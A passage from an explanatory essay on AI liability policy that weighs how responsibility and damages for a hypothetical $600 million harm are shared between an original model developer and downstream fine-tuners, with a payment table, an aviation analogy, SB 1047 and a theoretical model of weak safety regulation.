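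This solves much of the second problem, because Firm A still has to test for stripped refusals before release, whether or not B1 can. It solves less of the first, because each of the five fine-tuners would answer for its own run, but the danger might come from the combination. Aviation regulators deal with this by requiring a company that modifies a certified aircraft to show that the whole aircraft is still safe. Under the same rule for models, the latest modifier, who may be the student, would have to show that the whole model is safe. Williams and colleagues' trigger would help because it would require the full assessment only when somebody altered the safeguards or had reason to expect serious danger.

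Sharing responsibility does not settle who pays either. Suppose a jury assigns 80 percent of the blame for the $600 million to B1 and 20 percent to Firm A.

| Rule | Firm A pays | B1 pays | Victims receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm pays its own share | $120 million | $2 million | $122 million |
| Victims can collect everything from either firm | $598 million | $2 million | $600 million |
| As above, but Firm A pays nothing if it took reasonable care, and it did | $0 | $2 million | $2 million |

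Li's fear is most justified in the middle row, where Firm A in effect insures strangers against their own misconduct. The last row, which is close to what SB 1047's final text would have done, leaves the families with almost nothing. B1 lacks the money to cover the loss however the blame is divided, so legislators have to choose whether the victims, Firm A or a public fund bears it.

A shared rule also changes how much each firm does beforehand. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), by Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari, presents a mathematical model in which a regulator sets a minimum level of safety for the maker of a general-purpose AI model, for the specialist who adapts it to a particular market, or for both. The two firms agree in advance how to divide the revenue. A weak minimum that binds only the specialist can leave the finished product less safe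 than no minimum at all, because the maker can do less and leave the specialist to bring the product up to the low standard. Suitable minimums for both can improve safety and leave both firms better off, because each can rely on the other to do its part.

That is an argument against putting all the duties on Firm C or B3, although it comes from a theoretical model, not from observed companies. It also assumes that the two sides bargain. Firm A can bargain with Firm C over a paid contract, charging more for riskier uses and requiring Firm C to test its agent. But someone who downloads the weights pays Firm A nothing and makes few promises that Firm A can enforce. Firm A can then take the danger into account only when it decides whether to publish.
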